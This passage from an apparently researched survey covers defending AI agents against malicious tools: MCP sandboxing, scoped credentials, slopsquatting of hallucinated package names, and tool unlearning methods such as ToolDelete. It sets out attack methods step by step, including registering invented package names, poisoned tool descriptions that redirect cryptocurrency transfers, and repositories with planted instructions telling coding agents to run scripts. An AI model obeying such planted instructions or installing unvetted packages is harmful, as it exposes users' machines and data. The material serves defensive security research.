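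ACE limits the damage from a malicious tool but can't stop it from returning false data, such as a wrong fare that is still a valid number. Its check on data flows depends on the user labeling every source of information correctly, and a malicious email tool with clearance to handle a message can still copy it.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts the tool's code directly, so it can help even when the model behaves correctly and the plan is sound. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents one for MCP servers, modeled on Android app permissions. Each server comes with a list of the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user approves specific folders and web addresses, and a container blocks everything else.

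The researchers first wrote a server to steal an SSH key. It succeeded without the sandbox. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with the full restrictions, it couldn't open the key file.

They then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The sandbox stopped all the attacks in eight and some in a ninth. It blocked a map server and a weather server that secretly switched to another web address. It did not stop a clock tool whose poisoned description redirected cryptocurrency transfers, because a different tool, which had permission, made the transfers. It also could not fix a database flaw in a server that needed database access.

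The sandbox added a few tenths of a second when a server started and an average of at most 0.6 milliseconds to each operation. A model takes far longer than that to write one call, so speed is not a good reason to run tools without it.

Deciding what to allow is harder. Bühler and colleagues had a language model read the code of 296 popular servers and list the access each one needed. The model found that 83.1% needed the network, 79.6% read environment variables and 74.1% read files, so most servers legitimately need permissions that could also be used to steal data. The paper reports that these lists were 80.9% accurate, but that figure comes from 21 developers who gave a clear verdict, 17 of whom approved. The researchers also checked 48 servers more thoroughly and found that 96.4% of the individual permissions matched.

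Another weakness is that the sandbox downloads and installs the server's package before it restricts the network. A package that runs malicious code during installation, as the imitation mcp-server-postgres did, could send out anything already in the container.

Tallam and Miller point out a more basic limit: a sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a legitimate email from one that steals data. A system that checks each call against the user's permissions can make finer distinctions. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a simple file copy took about 2.3 milliseconds without a check and roughly 0.3 milliseconds longer with one such system. Two other policies stopped forbidden copies but also blocked legitimate actions, such as sending an unrelated note after the agent had read a sensitive file, or copying private data to a private folder where it was allowed to go.

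### Narrow credentials

A sandbox can't control what a tool does with a password or key on another company's service, so the credentials themselves have to be limited. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that a server's container inherit none of the host's credentials or environment variables. About four in five popular servers read such variables, so the user has to supply exactly the ones each server needs.

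*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends giving each tool its own short-lived token that lists what the tool may do. A calendar tool, for example, could get a token that lets it read appointments for an hour. Someone who stole that token could not use it to open the mailbox, and would lose access to the calendar when it expired.

A narrow credential helps only if it excludes the harmful action. Limiting postmark-mcp's key to sending email would have made no difference, because the tool needed that permission to do its job. A key that worked only for recipients the user had approved would have stopped the blind copy, provided the mail service enforced that limit on its own servers, where the tool's code could not change it.

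## Invented package names: tools that models recall and attackers register

TRUSTDESC and CaMeL protect agents that use tools someone has already chosen. An agent with a shell can also install a package whose name the model produced from memory, and sometimes no such package exists. This plausible but false output is called a package hallucination. If an attacker registers the name, the next agent that produces it installs the attacker's code.

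Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) traces the word to a conversation with Seth Larson about failed requests in registries' logs. Those requests would show which invented names were most worth claiming.

### One invented name, step by step

1. The attacker asks a model many programming questions and notes which of the packages it recommends don't exist.
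2. The attacker registers a frequently invented name on npm or PyPI and uploads a malicious package. Registration is free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.
3. A user asks an agent for a similar program. The model produces the same name and writes a command to install it.
4. The registry now has a package with that name and delivers it. The attacker's code can run during installation.

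Before the second step, the command would have failed, and the agent could have looked for another package. Registering the name removes that warning.

The attacker has to choose names in advance, so only names that the model invents repeatedly are useful. Suppose 10,000 users ask for similar programs and the model invents a package in 5% of its answers, or 500 times. If every invented name is different, registering one name catches at most one user. If half of the errors produce the same name, registering that name catches up to 250.

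### The first large study

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, published at USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and name the packages the code needed. Of the 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were of invented packages, which had 205,474 distinct names. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models.

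The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Many of the errors were therefore stable enough to exploit. However, 81% of the distinct names came from only one model, so an attacker who registered one name would typically have reached only one model's users.

### Models of 2026

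Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, which gave 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the package names against the live registries and counted a name as invented only if it did not exist when the model wrote it.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name |
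|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

These rates are close to those of the 2024 commercial models, and DeepSeek, the only open model in the group, no longer stands out. GPT-5.4-mini does well in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. The prompts have been public since January 2025 and may have been in the models' training data, which would make the rates too low.

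All five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of four companies' models at once. Earlier versions of the paper reported 127 shared names and higher rates, partly because they counted correct import statements (lines of code that load an installed package) as package names.

### Agents that can search first

The models Churilov tested answered from memory, but an agent can often look up a name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GitHub repositories in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. To download a repository, an agent needs the owner's name as well as the project's, and users usually give only the project's. Without search, six models got the owner wrong in 0.9% of requests for well-known projects from before 2019 and in 92.4% of requests for popular projects from 2025. Most of the 2025 projects were probably too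 new to be in the models' training data.

The researchers then gave web search to three models running in the coding agent Cursor CLI. Among 1,381 runs that produced a usable address, the address was correct 93.4% of the time when the agent searched and 0.9% when it didn't. The agent skipped the search in 32% of the runs. Whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never searched when told to clone a project, but usually did when asked to print the command for cloning it. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always searched in the first case and rarely in the second.

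Spira and colleagues also registered an owner name that models often invented for one popular project, and created a repository under it. Downloading a repository doesn't run its code, so they added instructions telling the agent to run a script or misuse its tools. Across six coding assistants, the whole attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the version of the attack.

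These rates don't carry over to packages, which an agent can usually install without knowing the owner. The closest figures for packages are in *Harmless Yet Harmful* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where three coding agents with an ordinary skill loaded ran commands to install invented packages in about 1% to 3% of cases. The agents were probably running an older open model, so newer models may do better.

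### Requests, installations and harm

Download counts were a poor guide to the number of users in the postmark-mcp case. They also don't show whether a package's code ran or whether an agent requested it.

Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early test by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called huggingface-cli. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads may have come from people who guessed the package name from the real software's command, which was also called huggingface-cli.

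The react-codeshift case is better evidence about agents. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the invented name to 47 skills that a language model wrote and a developer put on GitHub in October 2025. The model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the skills, and 237 repositories contained the name by January 14, 2026, when Eriksen registered it on npm with a harmless placeholder.

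The placeholder had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is a normal number of automated downloads for a new package. Automated downloads usually stop after the first day, but react-codeshift kept getting one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills. This is plausible, but the chart covers only 12 downloads over five days, and download counts don't show whether an agent or a person ran the command. Any such agents would not have needed to invent the name, because a model had already invented it once and the skill files contained it.

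*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a test that confirmed agents ran code uploaded under previously unregistered names. Researchers at an Israeli startup examined 8,265 documentation files that companies publish for AI agents and found references to unregistered packages or web domains in 120 of them. They claimed a handful of the names and uploaded packages that did nothing except report back when run. Within an hour, they received a report from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, Codex and the agent Hermes.

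| Case | Requests | Code ran | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | 30,000 downloads | Not established | None |
| react-codeshift | 1 to 4 a day after the first day | Not established | None |
| Names in company documentation | A few dozen or more | Yes, with agents involved | None |

Real attackers have registered such names too, though apparently not often. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study, someone registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months. One of these packages contained malware. npm removed it, and nobody has reported a victim. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22.

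Churilov also accidentally left the list of shared names public during those six months. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to rule out a modest one.

### Abandoned packages and lapsed domains

A model can also recommend a tool that existed during its training but has since disappeared. If the registry lets someone else take the name, or someone else registers the tool's lapsed web domain, the model's recommendation leads to whatever the new owner publishes there.

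Deleted packages seem to account for few of the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues found 12,871 packages that had been deleted from PyPI, and only 133 of them appeared among the 76,489 Python names that the models invented.

Churilov found that at least 23 of the names suggested by models had once been used for malware. This doesn't prove that the models remembered the malicious packages, since attackers and models both tend to choose plausible names. Churilov calls the names natural targets, but npm has put its own placeholders under 13 of them, and the security company Socket judged a similar placeholder impossible to exploit. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone but the names may be open for registration. Another 15 suggested names belonged to npm packages that were no longer published.

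The documentation test is the best evidence that agents will install a package from an outdated reference. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* warns about both hallucinated and outdated documentation. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, explained that a company's instructions can be correct when written and become dangerous once someone else claims an abandoned package or domain. The agents read the package names in a file, so the test does not show how often they would produce an abandoned name from memory.

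Old interfaces could be riskier still. If a model recalls the address of a discontinued online service and someone else has registered its lapsed domain, an agent might send the user's data and access key to the new owner. This is possible in principle, but none of these studies tested it or found an attacker doing it.

### Checking names against a list

The simplest check is whether a package exists, but it fails as soon as an attacker registers the name. It also misses existing packages that are wrong for the task. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is tabula-py, and the "tabula" on PyPI is an unrelated program last updated in 2012. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), half of the names that a detector flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes.

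An approved list is stronger because someone has to review a package before agents can install it. A newly registered name is not on the list, so the installation fails no matter how often the model suggests it. The list takes work to maintain, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, since every new package needs a decision. A list of popular packages is easier to maintain but excludes new and specialized ones. Control of a package can also change after approval. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw that exposed existing packages with 10 million downloads.

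The host also has to control which registry the agent uses. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a project's setup instructions directed agents to an untrusted registry. Of nine models, only Claude Opus 4.8 ever caught the malicious package, by unpacking it and reading the code before installation. Checking the package's name against a list of allowed names would not have helped if the name was on the list.

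A list can also guide the model while it writes. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that retrieving relevant package information first cut the average share of invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors names as the model generates them and is meant to prevent invented ones entirely. Even if it succeeds, the model can still choose a real package that is wrong or malicious.

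### Reserving names

Registries can block invented names before attackers claim them. After Churilov disclosed the shared names, PyPI found that its existing rules left 41 of more than 100 Python names open to registration. Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names.

Blocking every name a model might invent is impossible, but a short list could still help a good deal. The 104 shared names make up less than 5% of the distinct names in Churilov's data. They account for a much larger share of the times a model mentioned an invented package:

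2,699 ÷ 6,363 ≈ 42%

This share comes from one set of prompts, and attackers could switch to rarer names. Registries could update the list from their logs of failed requests, which also include the names agents actually try to install. Reservations by outside researchers such as Eriksen are a weaker solution because they protect users only while the researcher controls the package.

### Changing the model

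Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the models' own answers, with the invented names removed. The models then invented fewer names, but one became much worse at programming. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that targets the package names more precisely. The model answers programming questions, and a program compares the package names in its answers with a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. When a question stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and training continues.

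| Model and method | Invented names | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, fine-tuning | 16.1% → 2.7% | 51.4% → 25.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B, fine-tuning | 26.3% → 10.3% | 19.6% → 16.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, newer method | 21.2% → 2.6% | 67.0% → 68.6% |
| DeepSeek 16B, newer method | 27.8% → 6.1% | 77.4% → 73.2% |

The two methods were tested on different programming tasks, so only the changes within each row are comparable. The newer method clearly does less damage, but the researchers trained on 20 programming tasks and tested on 40 reworded versions of the same tasks, so the results don't show that the model invents fewer names on unrelated work.

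The method also depends on when the researchers save the list. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, training will teach the model to recommend it. Churilov's 1.1% registration rate suggests this would be rare. A package that its owner abandons later is a different problem, because the model was right to learn the name. Removing the name means making the model forget a real tool, which Cheng and Amiri set out to do.

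## ToolDelete: removing a tool from a model's weights

Tool unlearning changes a model's weights so that the model can no longer use a chosen tool but keeps its other abilities. Cheng and Amiri introduced the task at ICML 2025, along with a method called ToolDelete. They give privacy restrictions, outdated tools and security as reasons for removing a tool, and one of their examples is insecure tools from untrustworthy developers. Removing an insecure tool from the weights would protect every host that ran the changed model, without each host having to maintain its own list.

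### Three models and three conditions

ToolDelete starts from the tool-free model *f*₀ and the tool-augmented model *f* trained from it. It turns *f* into a new model, *f*′, which should have lost some of the tools (the forget tools) and kept the rest (the retained tools).

Most research on unlearning is about removing particular pieces of text, such as a person's address or a chapter of a book. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, consider it much harder to remove everything a model knows about a person, a book or a capability. Tool unlearning belongs to this harder group. ToolAlpaca, one of the datasets that Cheng and Amiri used, has about nine training examples per tool, and a model that forgot those examples could still know how to use the tool for other requests.

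Cheng and Amiri therefore define success by what the model knows about each tool. Let *g*(*f*, *t*) be the amount that model *f* knows about tool *t*. They set three conditions:

- *Deletion:* averaged over the forget tools, *g*(*f*₀, *t*) − *g*(*f*′, *t*) ≥ 0. The unlearned model knows no more about these tools than the model that never trained on them.
- *Retention:* averaged over the retained tools, *g*(*f*, *t*) − *g*(*f*′, *t*) ≈ 0. The unlearned model knows about as much about these tools as it did before.
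- *General ability:* on tasks that have nothing to do with tools, such as answering questions, *f*′ does about as well as *f*₀.

The conditions make sense, but the training objective that Cheng and Amiri print has a flaw. It minimizes a sum that includes the deletion difference, *g*(*f*₀, *t*) − *g*(*f*′, *t*). Suppose that *f*₀ scores 0.1 for knowledge of an email tool, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the unlearned model also scores 0.1, the difference is 0. If it still scores 0.9, the difference is −0.8, which is lower, so minimizing the term literally would favor keeping knowledge of the tool. The same subtraction does no harm for the retained tools, where more knowledge is desirable. For the forget tools, the term has to mean that *f*′ should match *f*₀, which is what the training procedure does.

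### One email tool, step by step

Suppose that *f* learned to use an email tool, and that its developer turns out to be dishonest. ToolDelete removes the tool in four steps:

1. It gives *f*₀ the requests that originally taught *f* to use the tool, and saves the answers. When a user asks for a report to go to Ann, *f*₀ might write a draft of the message or explain that it can't send email.
2. It trains a copy of *f* to give these answers in place of the tool calls.
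3. During the same training, it rehearses the retained tools with their original examples, so that the model doesn't also stop using the calendar.
4. It adds a vector to the model's weights to restore general ability. The vector is the difference between the weights of *f*₀ and those of a randomly initialized network of the same design. It roughly represents everything *f*₀ learned in its own training, and adding it takes no further training.

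The second step comes in two versions. The simpler one is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the answers from *f*₀ become the new correct answers. The other is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a forget tool, the preferred answer *y*₀ comes from *f*₀ and the rejected answer *y* is the old tool call. For a request *q*, the standard DPO loss is

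−log σ( β [ log( *f*′(*y*₀|*q*) ÷ *f*(*y*₀|*q*) ) − log( *f*′(*y*|*q*) ÷ *f*(*y*|*q*) ) ] )

where *f*(*y*|*q*) is the probability that *f* gives answer *y*, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls when *f*′ makes the tool-free answer more likely than *f* did, or the old call less likely. Fine-tuning only teaches the new answer, while DPO also pushes the old one down.

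A drawback of copying *f*₀ is that the unlearned model also learns to falsely state that it has sent the email if *f*₀ answers the request that way. The models in these experiments started from weak versions of *f*₀, so this may have happened fairly often.

The method also needs *f*₀, a version of the model from before the tool training. In 2023, researchers usually added tools to a finished chat model, so they had one. A company that mixes tool examples into a much longer training process may have no such model and would have to build a substitute. Even a genuine *f*₀ can know about a tool from the public code in its original training data. Matching *f*₀ leaves that knowledge in place, so ToolDelete is not designed to remove package names that a model learned before it was trained to call tools.

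### What remained after removing a fifth of the tools

Cheng and Amiri tested ToolDelete on three collections of tools and the models trained on them, removing either random tools or whole categories. Their main example is ToolAlpaca with 20% of its tools removed.

Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *ToolAlpaca*, built the collection from examples generated by language models. One model invented a user's requests, a second chose the tool calls, and a third made up realistic results, so the real services never ran. The collection has 3,938 examples for 426 tools, and a fifth of the tools would be about 85. A human reviewer checked a sample of 100 examples and judged the sequence of actions and the final answer correct in 80 of them. None of the tools was chosen because it was malicious, so Cheng and Amiri's experiments test the removal of ordinary tools.

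With the DPO version, the score on the forget tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7. The score on the retained tools rose from 73.1 to 75.1, possibly because of the extra rehearsal. Cheng and Amiri also trained a new model from *f*₀ without the forget tools, and it scored 38.5 on them.

These are good results for the retained tools, but they don't show that the forget tools are gone. The deletion condition compares *f*′ with *f*₀, and Cheng and Amiri give no score for *f*₀ on the forget tools. ToolDelete met its condition if *f*₀ would score 30, but if it would score 10, much of the tool training survived.

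The nearest substitute comes from Tang and colleagues. They started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and tested it on ten simulated tools before and after the training. None of the ten was in the training examples. GPT-4 judged whether both the calls and the final answer were right, and the score rose from 17.0 to 60.0. Cheng and Amiri report the same 60.0 for their original model on test tools, so they were probably using the same measure. If *f*₀ also scored 17.0 on the forget tools, then the share of the original gain left after unlearning would be

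(28.7 − 17.0) ÷ (75.7 − 17.0) ≈ 20%

This is only an illustration, because Vicuna's score of 17.0 is for different tools. On a second test with 11 real online services, Vicuna scored 7.9, so the right figure for *f*₀ could easily be lower or higher.

Qiu and colleagues explain that researchers traditionally judge an unlearned model by how closely it matches one retrained without the unwanted data. By that standard, a score of 28.7 is too low, because a model that had never trained on the forget tools scored 38.5. Such a model has learned from the other tools how to read documentation and write calls, and some of that skill carries over. An operator who wants to disable a malicious tool may be happy with the lower score, but it suggests that the training taught the model to avoid these tools as well as erasing what it had learned about them.

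### LiRA-Tool: checking whether a tool was in the training

A low score can also hide knowledge that the model still has but doesn't use. Cheng and Amiri therefore designed a second check, LiRA-Tool, which tries to tell from a model's behavior whether a given tool was ever in its training. Such checks are called membership inference attacks, because an outsider can use them to learn what a company trained on. LiRA-Tool adapts an earlier one, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which looks for single training examples. The basic procedure is:

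1. The tester trains "shadow" models, some with the tool in their training and some without it.
2. The tester writes a varied set of requests for the tool and measures how likely each shadow model is to produce the right calls. This gives two ranges of scores, one for each group.
3. The tester measures the same score for the unlearned model and calculates

   likelihood ratio = probability of this score among models trained with the tool ÷ probability among models trained without it

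4. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the model was trained on the tool.

The test requests need to vary because a test built on the original training examples could miss a model that had forgotten those examples but could still use the tool.

The threshold sets how often the test raises a false alarm. Cheng and Amiri report a true positive rate of 0.14 for ToolDelete at a false positive rate of 0.01. If a tester checked 100 tools that the model once learned and 100 that it never saw, the test would correctly flag about 14 of the first group and wrongly flag about one of the second. Random guessing at the same false positive rate would flag only about one of the first group, so the unlearned model still carries detectable traces of some of its deleted tools.

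The test checks for signs that a model was trained on a tool, not whether the model is still dangerous. A model may show signs of training on an email tool but be unable to write a working call to it. The tool-free answers that *f*′ learned could themselves be such a sign, if they are more uniform than those of a model that never saw the tool. A model may also pass the test but still write a correct call when someone phrases the request in an unusual way.

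### Ablations, cost and missing tests

Cheng and Amiri removed parts of the method one at a time and found that the deletion training, the rehearsal and the added weight vector all contributed. This is unsurprising given their purposes, since the deletion training alone does nothing to protect the retained tools.

ToolDelete took 74.8% less time than retraining. Retraining ToolAlpaca is already a small job, with fewer than 4,000 examples and a model of 7 billion parameters. The saving would matter more for a large commercial model, which can be impractical to retrain, but such a model is also the least likely to come with a clean *f*₀.

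The main limit on these results is the choice of models. Cheng and Amiri used 7-billion-parameter tool-augmented models from 2023, which depended on fine-tuning far more than current agents do. Vicuna's score of 17.0 before its tool training shows how little it could do from documentation alone. A 2026 model can use most tools it has never seen, so its *f*₀ would probably score high on the forget tools. A model trained to match that *f*₀ would then still be able to use the malicious tool whenever the tool's description was available.

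The experiments also didn't test attempts to restore the tool. An attacker could reword requests, add a partial example of the old call, or fine-tune the model on a few new examples. In other unlearning research, *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt. LiRA-Tool, a privacy attack, doesn't test recovery of the tool because it never tries to make the model use it.

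### Why not just take the tool off the list?

An operator who distrusts a tool can remove it from the host's list in seconds. If the agent can act only through listed tools, it matters little that the model may still call the tool from memory, which is Cheng and Amiri's objection. The host can reject the call before the tool does anything, such as send an email, and the user loses only a little time.

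Weights matter more in three other situations:

- The agent has a shell or open access to the web, so it can install the old package or send data to the old service's address without calling the delisted tool.
- Other people run the model. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control which tools other hosts offer or whether those hosts check names. Removing the tool from the weights before publication affects everyone who uses that release.
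- The model writes code that someone else will run. A programmer who accepts a suggested line may add the unwanted tool to a product, and no host checks a list at that point.

Even in these situations, simpler measures are often available. A sandbox can block the old service's address, and an approved list can stop an agent from installing a package it remembers. These measures work for any model, take effect at once and are easy to reverse if the accusation against the developer proves false. Unlearning mainly helps when the operator doesn't know every route to the tool, such as a copy of the package under another name.

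Unlearning also requires access to the model's weights. A company that rents access to Claude or GPT can't remove a tool from the model, so it has to wait for the provider or rely on its own host. Even after a developer publishes an unlearned model, anyone who has already downloaded the earlier version can keep running it.

A model's weights usually contain nothing about a newly published malicious tool, so ToolDelete has nothing to remove. It would not have helped against postmark-mcp, for example, which agents used only because it was on the host's list. ToolDelete is better suited to tools that were popular for years, appear often in training data, and later became dangerous because their owner changed or someone discovered a flaw.

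### Unlearning outdated functions in code models

The closest large experiment on such tools concerns programming libraries. Developers often mark a function as deprecated, meaning programmers should switch to a replacement. A model that learned from older code may keep suggesting the old function. Most deprecated functions are harmless, but they pose the same technical problem as a tool that has become unsafe. In both cases, the model learned the tool from public code, and no list kept by a host prevents the model from using it.

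Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tested eight unlearning methods on three small code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Coder, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder). They started with 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries and collected 65,596 pieces of real code that called the new function in a pair. They cut each piece off just before that call and had each model complete it five times, keeping only the cases where the model used the old function at least once. This left more than 7,000 cases across the three models.

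This selection avoids a weakness of many unlearning tests, which try to remove behavior that the model may never have shown. But it also means the starting rates don't measure how often the models use old functions in general.

The methods differ in what they do with the old completion. *Gradient ascent* trains the model to make the old completion less likely. *Gradient difference* does the same, but also trains on acceptable completions that the model had produced, much as ToolDelete also trains on retained tools. *Random labels* replaces the old completion with unrelated text. The researchers' version of DPO trains the model to favor the answer "I don't know", while ToolDelete's version trains it to favor an answer from *f*₀. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) makes the old completion less likely without supplying a preferred one. For comparison, the researchers included AdaLoRA-L,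 a model-editing method that trains the model to write the new function in place of the old one.

The table gives averages for the three models, calculated from the study's results. The last column is the score on HumanEval, a standard test of programming ability.

| Method | Completions with the old call | Completions with the new call | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 16.4% | 47.0% |
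| Gradient difference | 3.8% | 23.3% | 46.8% |
| NPO | 14.1% | 23.0% | 48.2% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 22.3% | 43.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.0% | 11.6% | 42.9% |
| Random labels | 0.2% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| Model editing (AdaLoRA-L) | 0.6% | 68.0% | 3.9% |

Methods that made the model forget the old call did not always make it produce the new one. Random labels almost eliminated the old call, but they also eliminated the new call and most of the model's ability to program. Model editing produced the new call in two thirds of completions but damaged general programming even more. Liu and colleagues recommend gradient difference as the best balance, and the results in the table support this. The forgetting also extended to code outside the training data, where the old call appeared in 3.7% of completions.

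In one of their examples, a program has to check whether an object has reached its goal. The old function for this is torch.norm and its replacement is torch.linalg.norm, but other functions also work. Before unlearning, one of five completions used the old function, one used the new one and three used something else. After gradient difference, none used the old function, two used the new one and three compared the positions in other ways. After model editing, all five used the new function. With random labels, four of the five completions were empty.

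Liu and colleagues argue that the new function shouldn't be compulsory, because programmers can often solve a problem in several ways. This seems right for dangerous tools too, since the first aim is to stop the model from using them. But an agent that has lost one tool and has no good replacement may choose another that is just as bad, so the middle column still matters.

Gradient difference had side effects that the HumanEval score doesn't show. The researchers gave the models similar code that involved neither the old function nor the new one. After unlearning, Qwen2.5-Coder made the same function call as before in 95% of these cases, StarCoder2 in 85% and DeepSeek-Coder in only 76%. Some of the changed completions may be just as good, but the researchers did not run the completed programs, so they don't know how many still worked.

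Results also varied by library. On code not used in training, models trained with gradient difference still produced the old call in 14% to 21% of completions for SciPy, a scientific library, depending on the model. The range for TensorFlow, a machine learning library, was 0.5% to 2.4%. An operator who relies on an average across libraries could therefore overestimate how well a particular tool was removed.

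For security, the most important finding is that gradient difference worked less well on functions deprecated after a model's training data ended. StarCoder2 still used the old call in 16.0% of cases for these functions, compared with 3.5% for functions that were already deprecated. For DeepSeek-Coder, the rates were 12.2% and 1.7%. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained after a deprecation has probably seen warnings and examples of the replacement, so it has already partly learned to avoid the old call, while a model trained earlier saw only code that treated the function as correct.

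A trusted tool that an attacker takes over after the model's training is in this second position. The training data contains years of recommendations for the tool and no warnings. The evidence is thin, since the second group contains only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder, but it suggests that removing such a tool is harder than the average indicates.

If a model still suggests a removed tool a few percent of the time, that is also a more serious problem for security than for maintenance. When a model suggests an outdated function in 4% of cases, programmers fix those lines as they come up. But if the old name now leads to an attacker's package, 1,000 such requests would produce about 40 dangerous suggestions, and the attacker needs only one of them to result in an installation on a valuable machine.

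An earlier system called REPLACEAPI, described by Liu and colleagues, leaves the weights alone. It checks the model's output for deprecated functions, puts in the replacement and has the model continue from there. They object that the checking and repeated generation slow down interactive work and that the old knowledge stays in the model. For a known list of dangerous names, those drawbacks may be acceptable. Gradient difference took an average of more than eight hours on one graphics processor, even for these small models, and someone would have to repeat the side-effect tests after each round. Adding a name to a filter takes a moment, and a working filter would also catch the few percent of uses that remain after deletion. However, the filter has to recognize every form of the name that the model might write.

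### Could the model still use the tool from its description?

Even if ToolDelete removes the email tool from the weights perfectly, the model can still learn how to call it from the context, because the host puts the tool's description there while its server is connected. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) made this argument about unlearning in general in *UnUnlearning*. If someone reintroduces the removed knowledge in the context, the model will behave as if it had never forgotten it. They conclude that even exact unlearning isn't enough to control what a model does, and that filters will still be necessary. The host's list of tools is such a filter, so an operator who removes a tool from the weights also has to remove it from the list.

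Unlearning can also have the opposite effect and damage a model's ability to use information in its prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) trained two models on facts about invented authors, removed some of the facts with six unlearning methods, and then asked questions with the answer included in the prompt. On the smaller model, Gemma-2B, performance fell by between 15.5% and 100%, depending on the method. Some of the unlearned models produced strings of repeated syllables when the subject came up.

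Methods that penalize the old answer damaged this ability the most. UNDIAL, which gives the model new targets to learn, preserved it best but was less effective at making the model forget. ToolDelete also supplies new answers, so a model unlearned with it might keep some ability to use a forgotten tool from its description. However, the DPO version also penalizes the old call, which might weaken that ability.

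Peng and colleagues treat the loss as a defect and repair it by adding a term to the training that rewards correct use of information in the prompt. This raised the average score for such questions across three methods from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma-2B and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B, out of a maximum of 1. The repair is an improvement for a company that has to erase a customer's records but still wants to answer questions about a document the customer uploads. If the tool is malicious, the same repair would help the attacker, who can still supply the tool's description. An operator might still want the repair if the tool was removed for an unintentional flaw and a corrected version is due to return.

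No published experiment seems to test this question directly for tools, but Cheng and Amiri's scores may partly answer it. In Tang and colleagues' setup, the prompt lists the available tools with their documentation. If Cheng and Amiri kept that format for the forget tools, their unlearned model scored only 28.7 even with the documentation in its prompt. It would then have been worse at following the documentation than the retrained model, which had never trained on those tools and scored 38.5.

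The retrained model's score doesn't fit this reading well, though. ToolAlpaca's original model scored 60.0 on tools it had never seen when it had their documentation. Leaving out a fifth of the training tools shouldn't lower the score that much, since Tang and colleagues found that a larger model trained on just ten tools still reached 51. The forget tools weren't unusually difficult either, because the original model did slightly better on them than on the retained ones. The test prompts may have contained less documentation, in which case the scores are weak evidence of how well a model can use a tool from its description.

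A simple, direct test would be to give the unlearned model the full description of a forget tool, compare its performance with that of *f*₀ and the retrained model on the same prompt, and then repeat the test with the tool renamed. If the model fails under the old name but succeeds under the new one, the training has taught it to avoid a word, and a dishonest developer can get around that by republishing the tool under a new name. If it fails under both names, it has probably lost something broader, and the researchers should check whether it can still use similar tools from honest suppliers.

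The second outcome would be a problem for any agent that works with MCP, because these agents are useful for their ability to read an unfamiliar tool description and write a correct call. A thief's email tool and an honest company's can have identical descriptions, and no change to the weights could make a model accept one and reject the other based on that text.

An agent with a search tool or a file reader may not need someone else to provide the description, because it can look up what was removed from its weights. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) examines this problem for removed facts.

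## OBLIVION and ATU: what agents recover after a removal

Deleting a tool from a host's list or from a model's weights doesn't delete the other records of it. An agent's old transcripts and saved files may still contain the tool's code, and its documentation may still be on the web. Studies published between August and October 2026 tested whether agents can use these records to recover what someone has removed.

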